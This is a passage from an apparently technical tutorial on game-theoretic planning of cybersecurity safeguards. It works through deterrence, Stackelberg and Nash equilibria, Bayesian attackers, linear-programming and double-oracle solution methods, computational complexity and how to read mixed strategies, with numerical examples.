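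Attack costs can still change the plan. Take two nodes with values of 30 and 20, as in one of Park and Dagher's scenarios. Suppose the best attack on the higher-value node is phishing, with an expected gain of 21 at a cost of 3. The best attack on the other node is SQL injection, which succeeds with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 12 at a cost of 7. Let x be the probability that the honeypot is at the higher-value node. Without attack costs, the nodes are equally attractive when 21(1 − x) = 12x, so x = 0.64. With the costs, they are equally attractive when 21(1 − x) − 3 = 12x − 7, so x = 0.76. The defender moves protection towards the node with the lower attack cost.

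An analyst can get this result from an ordinary zero-sum solver by subtracting each target's attack cost from its column, but the game value then no longer caps the defender's loss. At x = 0.64, the expected loss is 7.6 at either node. At x = 0.76, an attacker who doesn't mind the cost of 7 can attack the poorer node and cause an expected loss of 9.1.

Park and Dagher also report that larger networks favour the defender, whose average payoff rose from 39.02 with two nodes to 40.24 with four. The total value was 50 in every scenario, so this result is about splitting the same assets across more machines, not about adding machines that hold new assets.

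### Attackers who may stay away

So far, the attacker has had to attack something. Adding a "no attack" column to a zero-sum safeguard game matters only when attacking has a cost, because even a weak attack does some damage.

Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, study a defender who pays a fixed amount for each facility secured and an attacker who can pay to attack one facility or do nothing. Securing a facility protects it perfectly. In their example, three roads carry traffic at an average travel cost of 17, which rises to 20, 19 or 18 if an attack succeeds on the first, second or third road. If an attack costs 0.5, their formulas give these results, with the defender's total including travel and security:

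| Cost of securing a road | Attacker cannot see the plan | Attacker sees the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Secure the roads with probabilities 0.83, 0.75 and 0.50; attack with probability 0.55; total 17.9 | Same probabilities; no attack; total 17.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.67, 0.50 and 0; certain attack; total 18.9 | 0.83, 0.75 and 0.50; no attack; total 18.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.33, 0 and 0; certain attack; total 19.5 | Same probabilities; certain attack; total 19.5 |

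The probabilities 0.83, 0.75 and 0.50 are just high enough to deter an attack. A successful attack on the first road would add 3, but attacks there succeed only 17% of the time, so the average gain is 0.5, which equals the cost of attacking. The average gain also equals the cost on the other two roads.

When the defender's plan is secret, the attacker attacks at least some of the time in equilibrium. If no attack ever came, the defender would save money by leaving the roads unsecured, and attacking would become profitable again. A defender whose plan is visible and binding can stop the attacks altogether by protecting all three roads more heavily than in the Nash equilibrium. This is worth doing at a security cost of 0.8, but at 1.5 deterrence costs more than it saves.

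An attack probability of 0.55 can mean that 55% of a population of hackers attack and the rest stay away, rather than that a single attacker is choosing at random. Arce's *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* interprets such probabilities as the proportions of hackers who make each choice.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when deterrence is worth paying for. They consider an AI system, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools, with a weakness that the defender and the attacker are both trying to find. The defender buys a discovery rate m, through testing, and a repair rate μ, which determines how quickly staff end a successful break-in. The attacker observes both and then chooses a search effort a. The attacker finds the weakness first with probability ra/(ra + m),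 where r is how productive the search is. Access then lasts 1/μ on average and is worth v per unit of time. If effort costs c per unit, the attacker's expected payoff is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first unit of effort brings in vr/(mμ) and costs c, so the attacker stays away exactly when mμ ≥ vr/c. The defender can reach that threshold by finding weaknesses faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both.

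In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative units, v is 4, r and c are 1, and both of the defender's rates start at 1, so the product has to rise from 1 to 4. Each unit of time with an attacker inside costs the defender 8. Suppose that raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. The defender then has three options to compare:

- Spending nothing leads to an expected loss of 4, because the attacker gets in half the time and stays for one unit of time on average.
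- The cheapest deterrent raises the discovery rate to 2.31 and the repair rate to 1.73, and costs 3.43.
- The best choice raises them only to 1.09 and 1.63. This costs 1.40 and leaves an expected loss of 1.63, so the total is 3.03.

Deterrence is therefore affordable and better than doing nothing, but it is not the best choice. Under the best choice, the attacker gets in with probability 1/3. With the other numbers unchanged, deterrence is best only if discovery costs at most 1 per unit or repair costs at most 0.25.

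The model outputs two spending amounts with no probabilities, and it requires the attacker to know both rates. An outsider might learn roughly how well a company tests its product, but it seems much harder to learn how fast its staff would respond to a break-in that hasn't happened yet.

### Seeing nothing, the plan or the level

In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker sees its probabilities before choosing a target. Fielder and colleagues use simultaneous play, and attackers who rely on bought tools presumably rarely study one small firm's training policy before sending their emails.

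For a zero-sum game, this choice doesn't affect the plan. By the minimax theorem, an attacker who learns the probabilities gains nothing from them.

If the attacker can find out which level the firm is actually using this year, the probabilities no longer help, and the firm should choose the fixed level with the lowest worst-case cost, which is level 2, at 31. This is a concern for safeguards because many of them stay in place for months and some are easy to check from outside. For example, a commercial scanning tool can show whether a machine lacks a patch. *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (2021) models a defender who invests in the nodes of a control network before the attacker does, with zero-sum payoffs. Its baseline version assumes that each side knows the other's budget, which the paper calls idealistic.

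In general-sum games, being able to commit can be worth a lot. The thief who earns half as much per dollar from sales is an example. If this thief can see the firm's plan, the firm can put a probability slightly above 1/37 on level 1, which makes accounts the better target. Level 2 works well there, so the firm's expected cost falls from 28.1 to about 20.3. But a thief with different prices might still choose sales, and the firm's expected cost would then be about 30.9.

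Commitment can also make a move useful even when another move is always better. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader's first move gives the leader 1 or 3, depending on the follower's reply, and the second gives 0 or 2. The second move is worse by 1 against either reply, so with simultaneous play the leader never uses it and gets 1. If the leader instead commits to using each move half the time, the follower becomes willing to choose the reply that is better for the leader, who then averages 2.5. So if the game is general-sum and the attacker can see the plan, an analyst who deletes a level because another one beats it in every column, as the invented firm did with level 0, may delete something useful.

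### When both models give the same plan

Korzhyk and colleagues asked when a defender can plan without knowing what the attacker sees. This mattered in practice because Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals were already using software based on Stackelberg games to schedule checkpoints and marshals, and some attackers might strike without watching first. They studied games in which a defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets. Guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum.

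Every Stackelberg plan is provably also a Nash plan if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it. The airport checkpoints meet the second condition. The air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In tests without the second condition, on 1,000 random games per setting with one attack and groups of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg plan that was not a Nash plan.

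Korzhyk and colleagues also considered a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching and can only assign a probability to it. If the same plan is right against both kinds of attacker, it remains an equilibrium plan at any probability.

The result often fails for attackers who strike several targets at once. In one of their examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of three targets. The first target is very sensitive, and the defender loses 11 if it is hit without a guard and 10 if it is hit with one. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 without a guard and nothing with one. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, to make it unattractive. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard can't influence the attacker's choice and reduces the loss at the sensitive target by only 1, so the defender should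 never guard it and should split the guard's time between the other two. This matters when planning for an attacker who will try every staff group.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to safeguard games either, because guards in these models cost nothing to use, while safeguards have indirect costs. A firm-wide password policy also can't be switched off for one department. Wu and Amin's results show that costs can matter a lot. At a security cost of 0.8, the Stackelberg plan secures every road more heavily than the Nash plan, but the difference disappears if attacking is free.

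Observation also affects how much the attacker has to know. A watching attacker only needs to see the plan. The Nash equilibrium describes an attacker who isn't watching only if that attacker knows the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues think is much harder to justify. In the invented firm, the attacker's equilibrium probability of attacking accounts rose from 0.26 to 0.71 when the price of staff time doubled, and no outsider would know that price.

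### Several kinds of attacker

A firm may face fraudsters, vandals and competitors without knowing which will come next. A Bayesian game gives each type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability. The defender minimises its average loss over the types, each of which responds in its own way.

Suppose that some of the invented firm's attackers are fraudsters who only attack accounts, and the rest want to do as much damage as possible. If the firm starts from the plan that uses level 1 with probability 0.65, shifting probability from level 1 to level 2 saves it 12.5 per unit of probability against fraudsters. The same shift costs it 4.5 against the others, who would switch to sales. If f is the share of fraudsters, the shift is worthwhile when 12.5f > 4.5(1 − f), which means f > 0.26. The firm should use level 2 all the time if the share is above 0.26 and keep the original plan if it is below.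 A small error in the estimated share can therefore change the whole plan, and few small firms have good data on who attacks them.

These games are also harder to solve. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the known methods for Bayesian Stackelberg games work only for small security games, and that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time). Zhang and Malacaria (2021) developed a faster method in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games for Cyber-Security Decision Support* and used it to choose safeguards during an ongoing attack when the defender isn't sure which attack it is.

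### Matching the assumption to the situation

The choice usually depends on how good the evidence about the attacker is and whether the safeguard is visible from outside.

| Situation | What to assume | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use bought tools against many firms and their motives are unknown | Zero-sum; simultaneous or Stackelberg | Same plan either way; the game value caps the expected cost |
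| Attackers can check which level is in place | Zero-sum, with one fixed level chosen first | Mixing stops helping; choose the level with the lowest worst-case cost |
| Some targets clearly cost more to attack than others | Subtract attack costs from the columns and solve as zero-sum | More protection for targets that are cheap to attack; the game value is no longer a cap |
| There is good evidence of what each target is worth to the attacker | General-sum; Stackelberg if the attacker studies the plan | Protection depends on the attacker's values; a wrong guess can be expensive |
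| Attackers study the defence and can go elsewhere | Stackelberg with a "no attack" option | Extra protection may pay for itself by deterring attacks, but compare it with accepting some attacks |
| The attacker will hit several targets at once | Solve both the simultaneous and the Stackelberg game | The two plans can differ sharply |
| There are a few known types of attacker, and their shares can be estimated | Bayesian | The plan can change abruptly when a share crosses a threshold |

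## Computing the equilibrium

An analyst who has a cost table and an assumption about the attacker can calculate the equilibrium. The analyst can solve a game with two levels and two targets by hand, but a larger zero-sum table requires a linear program. Games with separate payoffs for each player require other methods, some of which become very slow as the tables grow.

### Two levels and two targets

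Suppose an organisation can apply a safeguard at a basic or a strict level, and an attacker can choose target A or target B. At the basic level the expected loss is 60 on A and 40 on B. At the strict level it is 20 on A and 35 on B, but strictness also has an indirect cost of 10. The cost table is:

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 40 |
| Strict | 30 | 45 |

The first step is to look for dominated moves, which are moves that do worse than some other move whatever the opponent does. This game has none. The defender does better with the strict level if the attacker targets A and with the basic level if the attacker targets B, so both levels stay in the table. The attacker does more damage at A if the level is basic and at B if it is strict, so both targets stay too.

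Let p be the probability of the basic level. An attack on A then costs 60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p on average, and an attack on B costs 40p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 5p. As with the guard and the two doors, the defender does best where the two are equal:

30 + 30p = 45 − 5p, so p = 15/35 = 3/7.

The Nash plan therefore uses the basic level with probability 3/7 and the strict level with probability 4/7, however the organisation implements these probabilities. The game value is 300/7, or about 42.9. The best single level is strict, which costs 45 in the worst case, so mixing lowers the worst-case expected cost by about 5%.

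If the attacker picks A with probability q, the basic level costs 40 + 20q and the strict level costs 45 − 15q. The two costs are equal at q = 1/7, where each is again 42.9.

Fielder and colleagues have a formula for the two-by-two case. Write l for basic and l′ for strict, and let ΔS be the loss on B minus the loss on A at a given level, leaving out indirect costs. The probability of the basic level is

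φ* = ΔS(l′) / [ΔS(l′) − ΔS(l)].

Here ΔS(l) = 40 − 60 = −20 and ΔS(l′) = 35 − 20 = 15, so φ* = 15/35 = 3/7, as before.

Their formula for the attacker's probability of choosing A needs more care:

θ* = [ΔS(A) − ΔC + ΔS(l′) − ΔS(l)] / [ΔS(l′) − ΔS(l)],

where ΔS(A) is the change in the loss on A from basic to strict and ΔC is the extra indirect cost. With losses as positive numbers this is (−40 − 10 + 15 + 20)/35 = −3/7, which can't be a probability. With losses as negative payoffs it is (40 − 10 − 15 − 20)/(−35) = 1/7, the right answer. This is one of the places where the paper's inconsistent signs matter.

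The defender's formula contains no indirect cost, so it gives 3/7 even when one level is better against both targets. It is valid only after the analyst has ruled out dominated moves.

### Raising the indirect cost

Let c be the indirect cost of the strict level, so that the defender's total loss under strict is 20 + c on A and 35 + c on B. Before counting c, moving from basic to strict reduces the loss by 40 on A and by 5 on B. If c is below 5, strict lowers the total loss on both targets, and the defender should use it everywhere. If c is above 40, strict raises the total loss on both targets, and the defender should stay at the basic level.

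Between 5 and 40 the defender mixes, and the two targets are equally attractive when

60p + (20 + c)(1 − p) = 40p + (35 + c)(1 − p).

The term c(1 − p) is on both sides and cancels, so p = 3/7 whatever c is. The attacker's probability of choosing A is (c − 5)/35 and the game value is (260 + 4c)/7, so both of these do move:

| Indirect cost c | Probability of basic | Attacker's probability of A | Game value | Worst case of the best single level |
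|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| 10 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 42.9 | 45 |
| 25 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 51.4 | 60 |
| 39 | 3/7 | 34/35 | 59.4 | 60 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The defender's mix does not depend on c, for the same reason that the invented firm's plan did not depend on the price of staff time. The attacker's probabilities depend heavily on c because they have to make the two levels equally good for the defender. As strictness gets more expensive, the defender would drop it unless attacks on A, where it helps most, became more common.

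Larger games behave the same way if the indirect cost depends only on the level. The plan stays fixed over a range of costs and jumps when the levels or targets in use change.

This is convenient when the indirect cost is hard to estimate, since 10 and 30 lead to the same plan. But the plan also stays the same when the indirect cost is high enough to cancel almost all of its benefit. At c = 39 the plan still uses the strict level 4/7 of the time, which costs 22.3 in lost time and inconvenience and lowers the guaranteed cost only from 60 to 59.4. If the attacker picks B, the plan still costs 59.4, while the basic level would cost 40. The plan does better than the basic level only against an attacker who picks A more than 97% of the time. An analyst should always compare the game value with the worst case of the best single level, and question a complicated plan that gains almost nothing.

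### The linear program

With more levels and targets, the analyst no longer knows in advance which of them the equilibrium uses. A linear program settles this and finds the probabilities at the same time. For a cost table M(j, i) with levels j and targets i, it is:

minimise v

subject to Σⱼ p(j) M(j, i) ≤ v for every target i,

Σⱼ p(j) = 1, and p(j) ≥ 0 for every level j.

The variable v is a cap on the expected cost. Every target has to stay under it, so making v as small as possible means lowering the cost of the worst target. For the two-level example the program is:

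minimise v

subject to 60p₁ + 30p₂ ≤ v (target A),

40p₁ + 45p₂ ≤ v (target B),

p₁ + p₂ = 1, p₁ ≥ 0, p₂ ≥ 0.

A solver returns p₁ = 3/7, p₂ = 4/7 and v = 300/7. Deleting dominated levels first is unnecessary because the solver gives them probability 0, though it may not if they only tie, a case discussed below.

The attacker's program mirrors the defender's. It maximises w subject to Σᵢ q(i) M(j, i) ≥ w for every level j, where w is a floor under the defender's cost. The floor can't be above the cap, and at the optimum the two are equal, which is the minimax theorem again. Most solvers return the attacker's solution along with the defender's, as the "dual values" or "shadow prices" of the target constraints. In the example these are 1/7 and 6/7, though a solver may report them with a minus sign.

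The defender always has an optimal plan that uses no more levels than there are targets. With two targets, the defender never needs more than two levels, however many the safeguard has. The same limit applies to packages in the full game, so the firm with 15,625 packages and 36 targets needs to mix at most 36 packages. Its table has 562,500 entries, which an ordinary solver on a laptop can handle. The method that solves a separate game for each maximum level runs the same program with fewer rows.

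### Games with two separate tables

The linear program finds an equilibrium because the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. If their goals are not directly opposed, a plan that limits the defender's worst-case loss is still cautious, but it may not be part of a Nash equilibrium.

Support enumeration is the easiest of the other methods to understand. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of moves that have positive probability. Nashpy's *Support enumeration*, a page from the manual of a free Python library for two-player games, sets out a procedure along these lines:

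1. Pick a set of levels and a set of targets as candidate supports.
2. Solve for the defender's probabilities that make the chosen targets equally good for the attacker, and for the attacker's probabilities that make the chosen levels equally good for the defender. These are linear equations.
3. Discard the result if any probability is negative.
4. Check that no level or target outside the supports would do better.
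5. Repeat for every other pair of supports.

Suppose in the two-level example that the attacker gains only the loss and nothing from the defender's indirect cost. The attacker's payoffs from targets A and B are then 60 and 40 at the basic level and 20 and 35 at the strict level. All four pairings of one level with one target fail at step 4. For instance, basic and A fails because the defender would switch to strict. With both levels and both targets in use, the attacker is indifferent between the targets when 60p + 20(1 − p) = 40p + 35(1 − p), so the defender chooses basic with probability p = 3/7. The attacker's probability, 1/7, comes from making the defender indifferent between the levels, using the defender's own costs. Neither player has an unused option to switch to, so this is an equilibrium.

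That makes five pairs of equal size. There are also four of unequal size, such as both levels against A alone. According to QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria*, the manual of a software package for economists, pairs of equal size are enough to find every equilibrium if the game is non-degenerate, meaning that a mix of k moves never has more than k best responses. For 5 levels and 36 targets there are 749,397 pairs of equal size, each with two small sets of equations, which a computer can solve. For the 15,625 packages, checking every pair is infeasible, since there are about 4.5 quadrillion pairs with three packages and three targets alone.

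The Lemke-Howson algorithm, published in 1964, avoids trying every pair. It relies on a way of describing equilibrium: in each player's strategy, every move is either unused or a best response. The algorithm starts from a point where this holds for every move but one, and changes one player's strategy at a time until it holds for that move too. Starting with the basic level, the example takes four steps:

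- The defender plays basic. The attacker's best response is A.
- The attacker plays A. The defender's best response is strict.
- The defender adds strict to the mix until B becomes as attractive as A, which happens at 3/7 and 4/7.
- The attacker adds B until basic becomes as good as strict, at 1/7 and 6/7. Every move in use is now a best response, so the algorithm stops.

Each step is a small linear algebra calculation, and the path can't loop in a non-degenerate game. The path is usually short, but in some games its length grows exponentially with the number of moves. Each run finds only one equilibrium. Starting from a different move may lead to another, but there is no guarantee of finding them all.

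A third approach is to solve the whole problem with a general optimiser. *A Cyber-Security Investment Game for Networked Control Systems* (Shukla, Chakrabortty and Duel-Hallen, 2018) does this for a game about which nodes of a power network to protect. Both players pay for each node they protect or attack, so the game is general-sum. The program solves for both players' probabilities, a cap f on what the attacker could get and a cap g on what the defender could get. It maximises the sum of the two expected payoffs minus f and g. No player can get more than their cap, so the result can't be above 0, and it is exactly 0 at an equilibrium. The objective is not linear, so a solver can get stuck, but a result below 0, such as −2, shows that it hasn't found an equilibrium.

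Stackelberg plans are easier to compute. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method that solves one linear program for each attacker move. Each program finds the defender's best plan among those that make that move a best response for the attacker. The analyst then keeps whichever of these plans is best for the defender.

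For the invented firm and the thief who earns half as much per dollar from sales, the program in which the thief prefers accounts gives a cost of 20.3, and the one in which the thief prefers sales gives 30.9. The firm picks the first, which gives the plan described earlier, with a probability just above 1/37 on one session a year.

### How hard the calculation gets

Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the table. Solving one program for each target also takes polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in games where each player has a separate payoff table.

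There is good evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding one is PPAD-complete for games with four players, and Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two players. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete even when a small error is allowed, provided the allowed error shrinks as the payoff table grows.

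PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. These problems can be pictured as a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Following the arrows always leads to one, but the path may be extremely long. The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows a path of this kind. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

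NP-completeness describes hard yes-or-no questions. The term doesn't fit the search for an equilibrium, because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls the search "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be" given that fact.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium is of limited help. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guarantee from a polynomial-time method for two players is an ε of about 0.31. On a table with costs from 0 to 100, a player could still gain up to 31 by changing strategy, so this guarantee is useless for choosing safeguards.

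For smaller errors, a computer can search through all the mixes that use only a few moves. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that this works because a game with N moves per player always has an approximate equilibrium, with error ε, in which each player mixes only about (log N)/ε² moves. Golowich (2026) proved in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that no method can be much faster if certain conjectures about PPAD are true.

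Conjectures like these can turn out to be false. Deng and colleagues cite recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic that report refuting a related one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. They note that these results don't directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows for speedups of that size.

These results matter for an analyst who wants the Nash equilibrium of a large game over whole packages against an attacker whose payoffs are unrelated to the defender's. That analyst should probably consider a Stackelberg plan instead. The results matter little for a game over a single safeguard, because with five levels even trying every pair of supports finishes quickly. They also don't matter for general-sum games that are equivalent to zero-sum games, such as those in which the attacker's gain is a fixed share of the loss.

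### Adding moves as they become useful

Some games are too large to write out in full. Twenty safeguards with five levels each give about 95 trillion packages, too many for a linear program to have a variable for each. But if there are only 36 targets, an optimal plan needs at most 36 packages, so the difficulty is finding those packages without listing all the others.

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, presents the double oracle method. The method starts with a few moves for each player and solves that small game. Two procedures, called oracles, then find each player's best reply in the full game. If either reply is better than the player's current strategy, the method adds it to the small game and solves again. When used to plan a robot's path past sensors placed by an opponent, the method was at least ten times faster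 than solving the full linear program.

A small example shows the steps. Add a third level, continuous checking, to the two-level game, with an indirect cost of 20, and add a third target, C:

| | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Strict | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Continuous | 25 | 52 | 33 |

No level or target dominates another. Starting with only the basic level and target A, the method runs like this:

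| Round | Levels and targets in the small game | Solution of the small game | Better reply in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic; A | Basic against A, cost 60 | Defender: continuous, cost 25 |
| 2 | Basic, continuous; A | Continuous against A, cost 25 | Attacker: B, cost 52 |
| 3 | Basic, continuous; A, B | Basic with probability 0.57, attack on A with probability 0.26, cost 45.1 | Defender: strict, cost 41.2 |
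| 4 | All three levels; A, B | Basic 3/7, strict 4/7, attack on A with probability 1/7, cost 42.9 | None |

The method never adds target C, and continuous checking ends up with probability 0.

Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the game value. In round 3, the defender's plan costs at most 45.1 on any target, including C, so the value is at most 45.1. Every level costs at least 41.2 against the attacker's mix, so the value is at least 41.2. An analyst who stopped there would know that the plan was at most 3.9 worse than the best one.

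If both best replies are exact, the method always finishes, because each round before the last adds at least one new move and there are finitely many moves. *CAP-DO* (2026), which proposes a way to choose better starting moves, therefore bounds the number of additions by the number of moves missing at the start. With 95 trillion packages, that bound is too large to be useful. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs multi-stage games where an equilibrium mixes only two strategies per player, yet the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game if the starting moves and the choices between ties are unlucky.

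In practice, double oracle tends to do better than this. It works well when equilibria use relatively few moves, and according to *Contested Route Planning* (2025), games about routes and patrols on real maps often have such equilibria.

How well the method works for safeguards depends on its oracles. The attacker's oracle is trivial because it only compares 36 expected costs. The defender's oracle has to find the affordable package with the lowest expected cost against the attacker's current mix, which is at least as hard as a knapsack problem.

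Lin and colleagues (August 2026) study a game in which a defender places sensors on network links, within limits on budget, server load and false alarms, while an attacker picks routes to valuable targets. If the attacker can see the sensors, a shortest-path calculation quickly finds the attacker's best routes. But finding the best sensor placement is NP-hard, even with a single type of sensor that never misses and no constraint except the number of sensors.

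They prove this by showing that a fast method for placing sensors would also solve the clique problem, which asks for a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

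Randomising makes the sensor game harder to solve. Once the defender mixes several sensor placements, even the attacker's best reply is NP-hard to find, and so is the defender's best reply to a mix of routes. The double oracle algorithm has to compute both.

However, NP-hardness describes only the worst case. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that existing tools can often solve, or nearly solve, practical instances of hard problems such as mixed-integer programs, which are the usual way to write a knapsack problem for a solver. An organisation with twenty safeguards may well be able to compute its best package exactly.

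When the method can't search for a better reply exactly, it can use an approximate search. Lin and colleagues add moves found by a heuristic, and on networks small enough to solve exactly, the defender's Nash payoff differed from the exact one by 0.47% on average. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find the replies. With either approach, failing to find a better reply no longer guarantees that none exists.

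### When there is more than one equilibrium

A zero-sum game can have several Nash plans. They all have the same guaranteed cost, but they aren't equally good in other ways.

The two-level example has a tie when the indirect cost of strictness is exactly 5. Strict then costs 25 against A and 40 against B, while basic costs 60 and 40. An attack on B costs 40 whatever the defender does, so any plan that uses the basic level with probability between 0 and 3/7 is a Nash plan, because it keeps the cost of an attack on A at or below 40. If the attacker mistakenly attacks A, always using the strict level costs 25, while the plan with 3/7 on basic costs 40. A linear programming solver may return either plan, and its output usually doesn't show that others exist.

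The remedy is to solve a second linear program that fixes the guaranteed cost at its best value, 40 in this case, and optimises another objective among the plans that achieve it. The resulting plan depends on that objective. Minimising the average cost over the two targets leads to strict everywhere. If the strict level is more expensive to buy, minimising the direct cost leads to the plan with 3/7 on basic. *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* breaks ties by choosing the cheapest of the defender's optimal strategies. Panda and colleagues treat different equilibria as alternative plans and compare them when they allocate the budget.

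Near-ties deserve the same treatment, and they are more common than exact ones. At an indirect cost of 5.1, the only Nash plan is again 3/7 and 4/7, which guarantees a cost of at most 40.06. Being strict everywhere guarantees at most 40.10 and costs only 25.1 if the attacker goes for A. Few managers would give up that saving of 15 to improve the worst case by 0.04, so it makes sense to let the second program exceed the best guaranteed cost by a small margin, such as 1%.

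When the players have separate payoff tables, the choice of equilibrium matters more. Nashpy's *A library to compute equilibria of 2 player normal form games* includes a two-by-two game with three equilibria. Each player gets 2 in the first, 3 in the second, and 1.5 in the third, where both players mix. If they aim for different equilibria, one gets 0 and the other gets 1. Support enumeration finds all three equilibria, but Lemke-Howson finds only the two without mixing, even when started from each of the four possible moves. So a single solver run on a general-sum game gives little information about what else could happen.

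Ties can also make the software fail. In an example in Nashpy's *Handle Degenerate games*, two of the three rows are identical. Support enumeration returns two equilibria, but Lemke-Howson gives one player a probability of one third on each row and returns "nan" (not a number) for the other. A safeguard table has identical rows whenever two levels have the same efficacies and indirect cost, which can easily happen if an expert has scored both as "medium". Merging the two rows before solving avoids the problem.

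### Checking that neither player gains by deviating

Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, and the check is the same whichever method found it. As Lin and colleagues explain, it only has to test whether either player would gain by switching to a single move, because a mixture can't do better than the best move in it.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's plan and the attacker's mix are both optimal if the plan's cost on its worst target equals the cost of the cheapest level against that mix. In the two-level example, both costs are 42.86.

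The gap between a plan's worst-case cost and the lowest cost of any safeguard level against a fixed attacker mix limits how far the plan can be from the best one. For example, an even split between basic and strict costs 45 on A and 42.5 on B, so its worst case is 45. If the attacker chooses A with probability 1/7 and B with probability 6/7, the lowest cost of any level is 42.86, so the even split is at most 2.14 worse than the best plan. Rounding the Nash plan to 0.4 and 0.6 gives a worst case of 43, only 0.14 above the best, so one decimal place is enough here.

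When the players have separate payoff tables, the analyst uses each player's own table to calculate how much that player could gain by switching moves. If both gains are 0, the plans are a Nash equilibrium. The check has to cover every move in the full game, including levels the analyst deleted and packages double oracle never added.

The check won't reveal a wrong sign if it uses the same wrong table as the solver, and a small test case may not reveal it either. If the signs are reversed in the two-level example, so that the defender tries to raise the cost and the attacker tries to lower it, the solver still returns 3/7 and 1/7, with the same value. The equations that make each player indifferent don't change when both objectives flip.

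The invented firm's three-level training table is a better test. With the right signs, the firm never uses level 0, no training. With the signs reversed, level 0 looks better than one session a year, and the solver recommends no training with probability 0.52 and four sessions with probability 0.48. Checking this plan against the correct table shows the error, because the plan costs 30.5 against the attacker's supposed mix, while one session a year would cost 26.8.

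## Turning probabilities into instructions

For the two-level example, the solver assigns probability 3/7 to the basic level and 4/7 to the strict one. A manager can't act on these numbers without knowing what they mean. They could be the odds in a real lottery, shares of the year, shares of the organisation's devices or staff, or a degree of effort. Each reading leads to different instructions, and each keeps the guaranteed cost of 42.9 only under certain conditions.

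Panaousis and colleagues leave the choice to the defender. In one example, a vulnerability-scanning plan gives regular scanning a probability of 0.7 and real-time scanning 0.3. They translate this as real-time scanning for the most important 30% of devices and regular scanning for the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, they read a similar plan as using one level 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. Panda and colleagues translate probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 as training 20% of users once, when they join, and 80% every year. They also mention time averages and beliefs about the other player as possible meanings.

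### Drawing a level at random

The most literal option is to draw one level at random at the start of each period, using the plan's probabilities, and apply it everywhere. The expected-cost formula describes exactly this, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as they pick a target without knowing the result of the draw.

The 42.9 is an average, and any single attack costs 60, 40, 30 or 45. As with the invented firm, mixing stops helping if the attacker finds out which level is in place. The expected cost is then 3/7 × 60 + 4/7 × 45 = 51.4, compared with 45 for always being strict.

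### What theorists think a mixed strategy is

Game theorists disagree about whether anyone plays such lotteries. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the usual interpretation of a strategy doesn't match how theorists use the concept, and that this often causes confusion. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose, for example when they bluff in poker or audit taxpayers. But a tax authority wants taxpayers to know its policy and cares which policy it has, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between all the moves in the mix, so it's unclear why they would use a lottery.

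In a zero-sum game, the defender does have a reason to use the equilibrium mix, which is to cap the expected cost. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* offers a way to make this precise by supposing that each player thinks the opponent might find out the mix. In the two-level example, any such chance, however small, makes 3/7 strictly the best choice, because any other mix would cost more if the attacker learned it.

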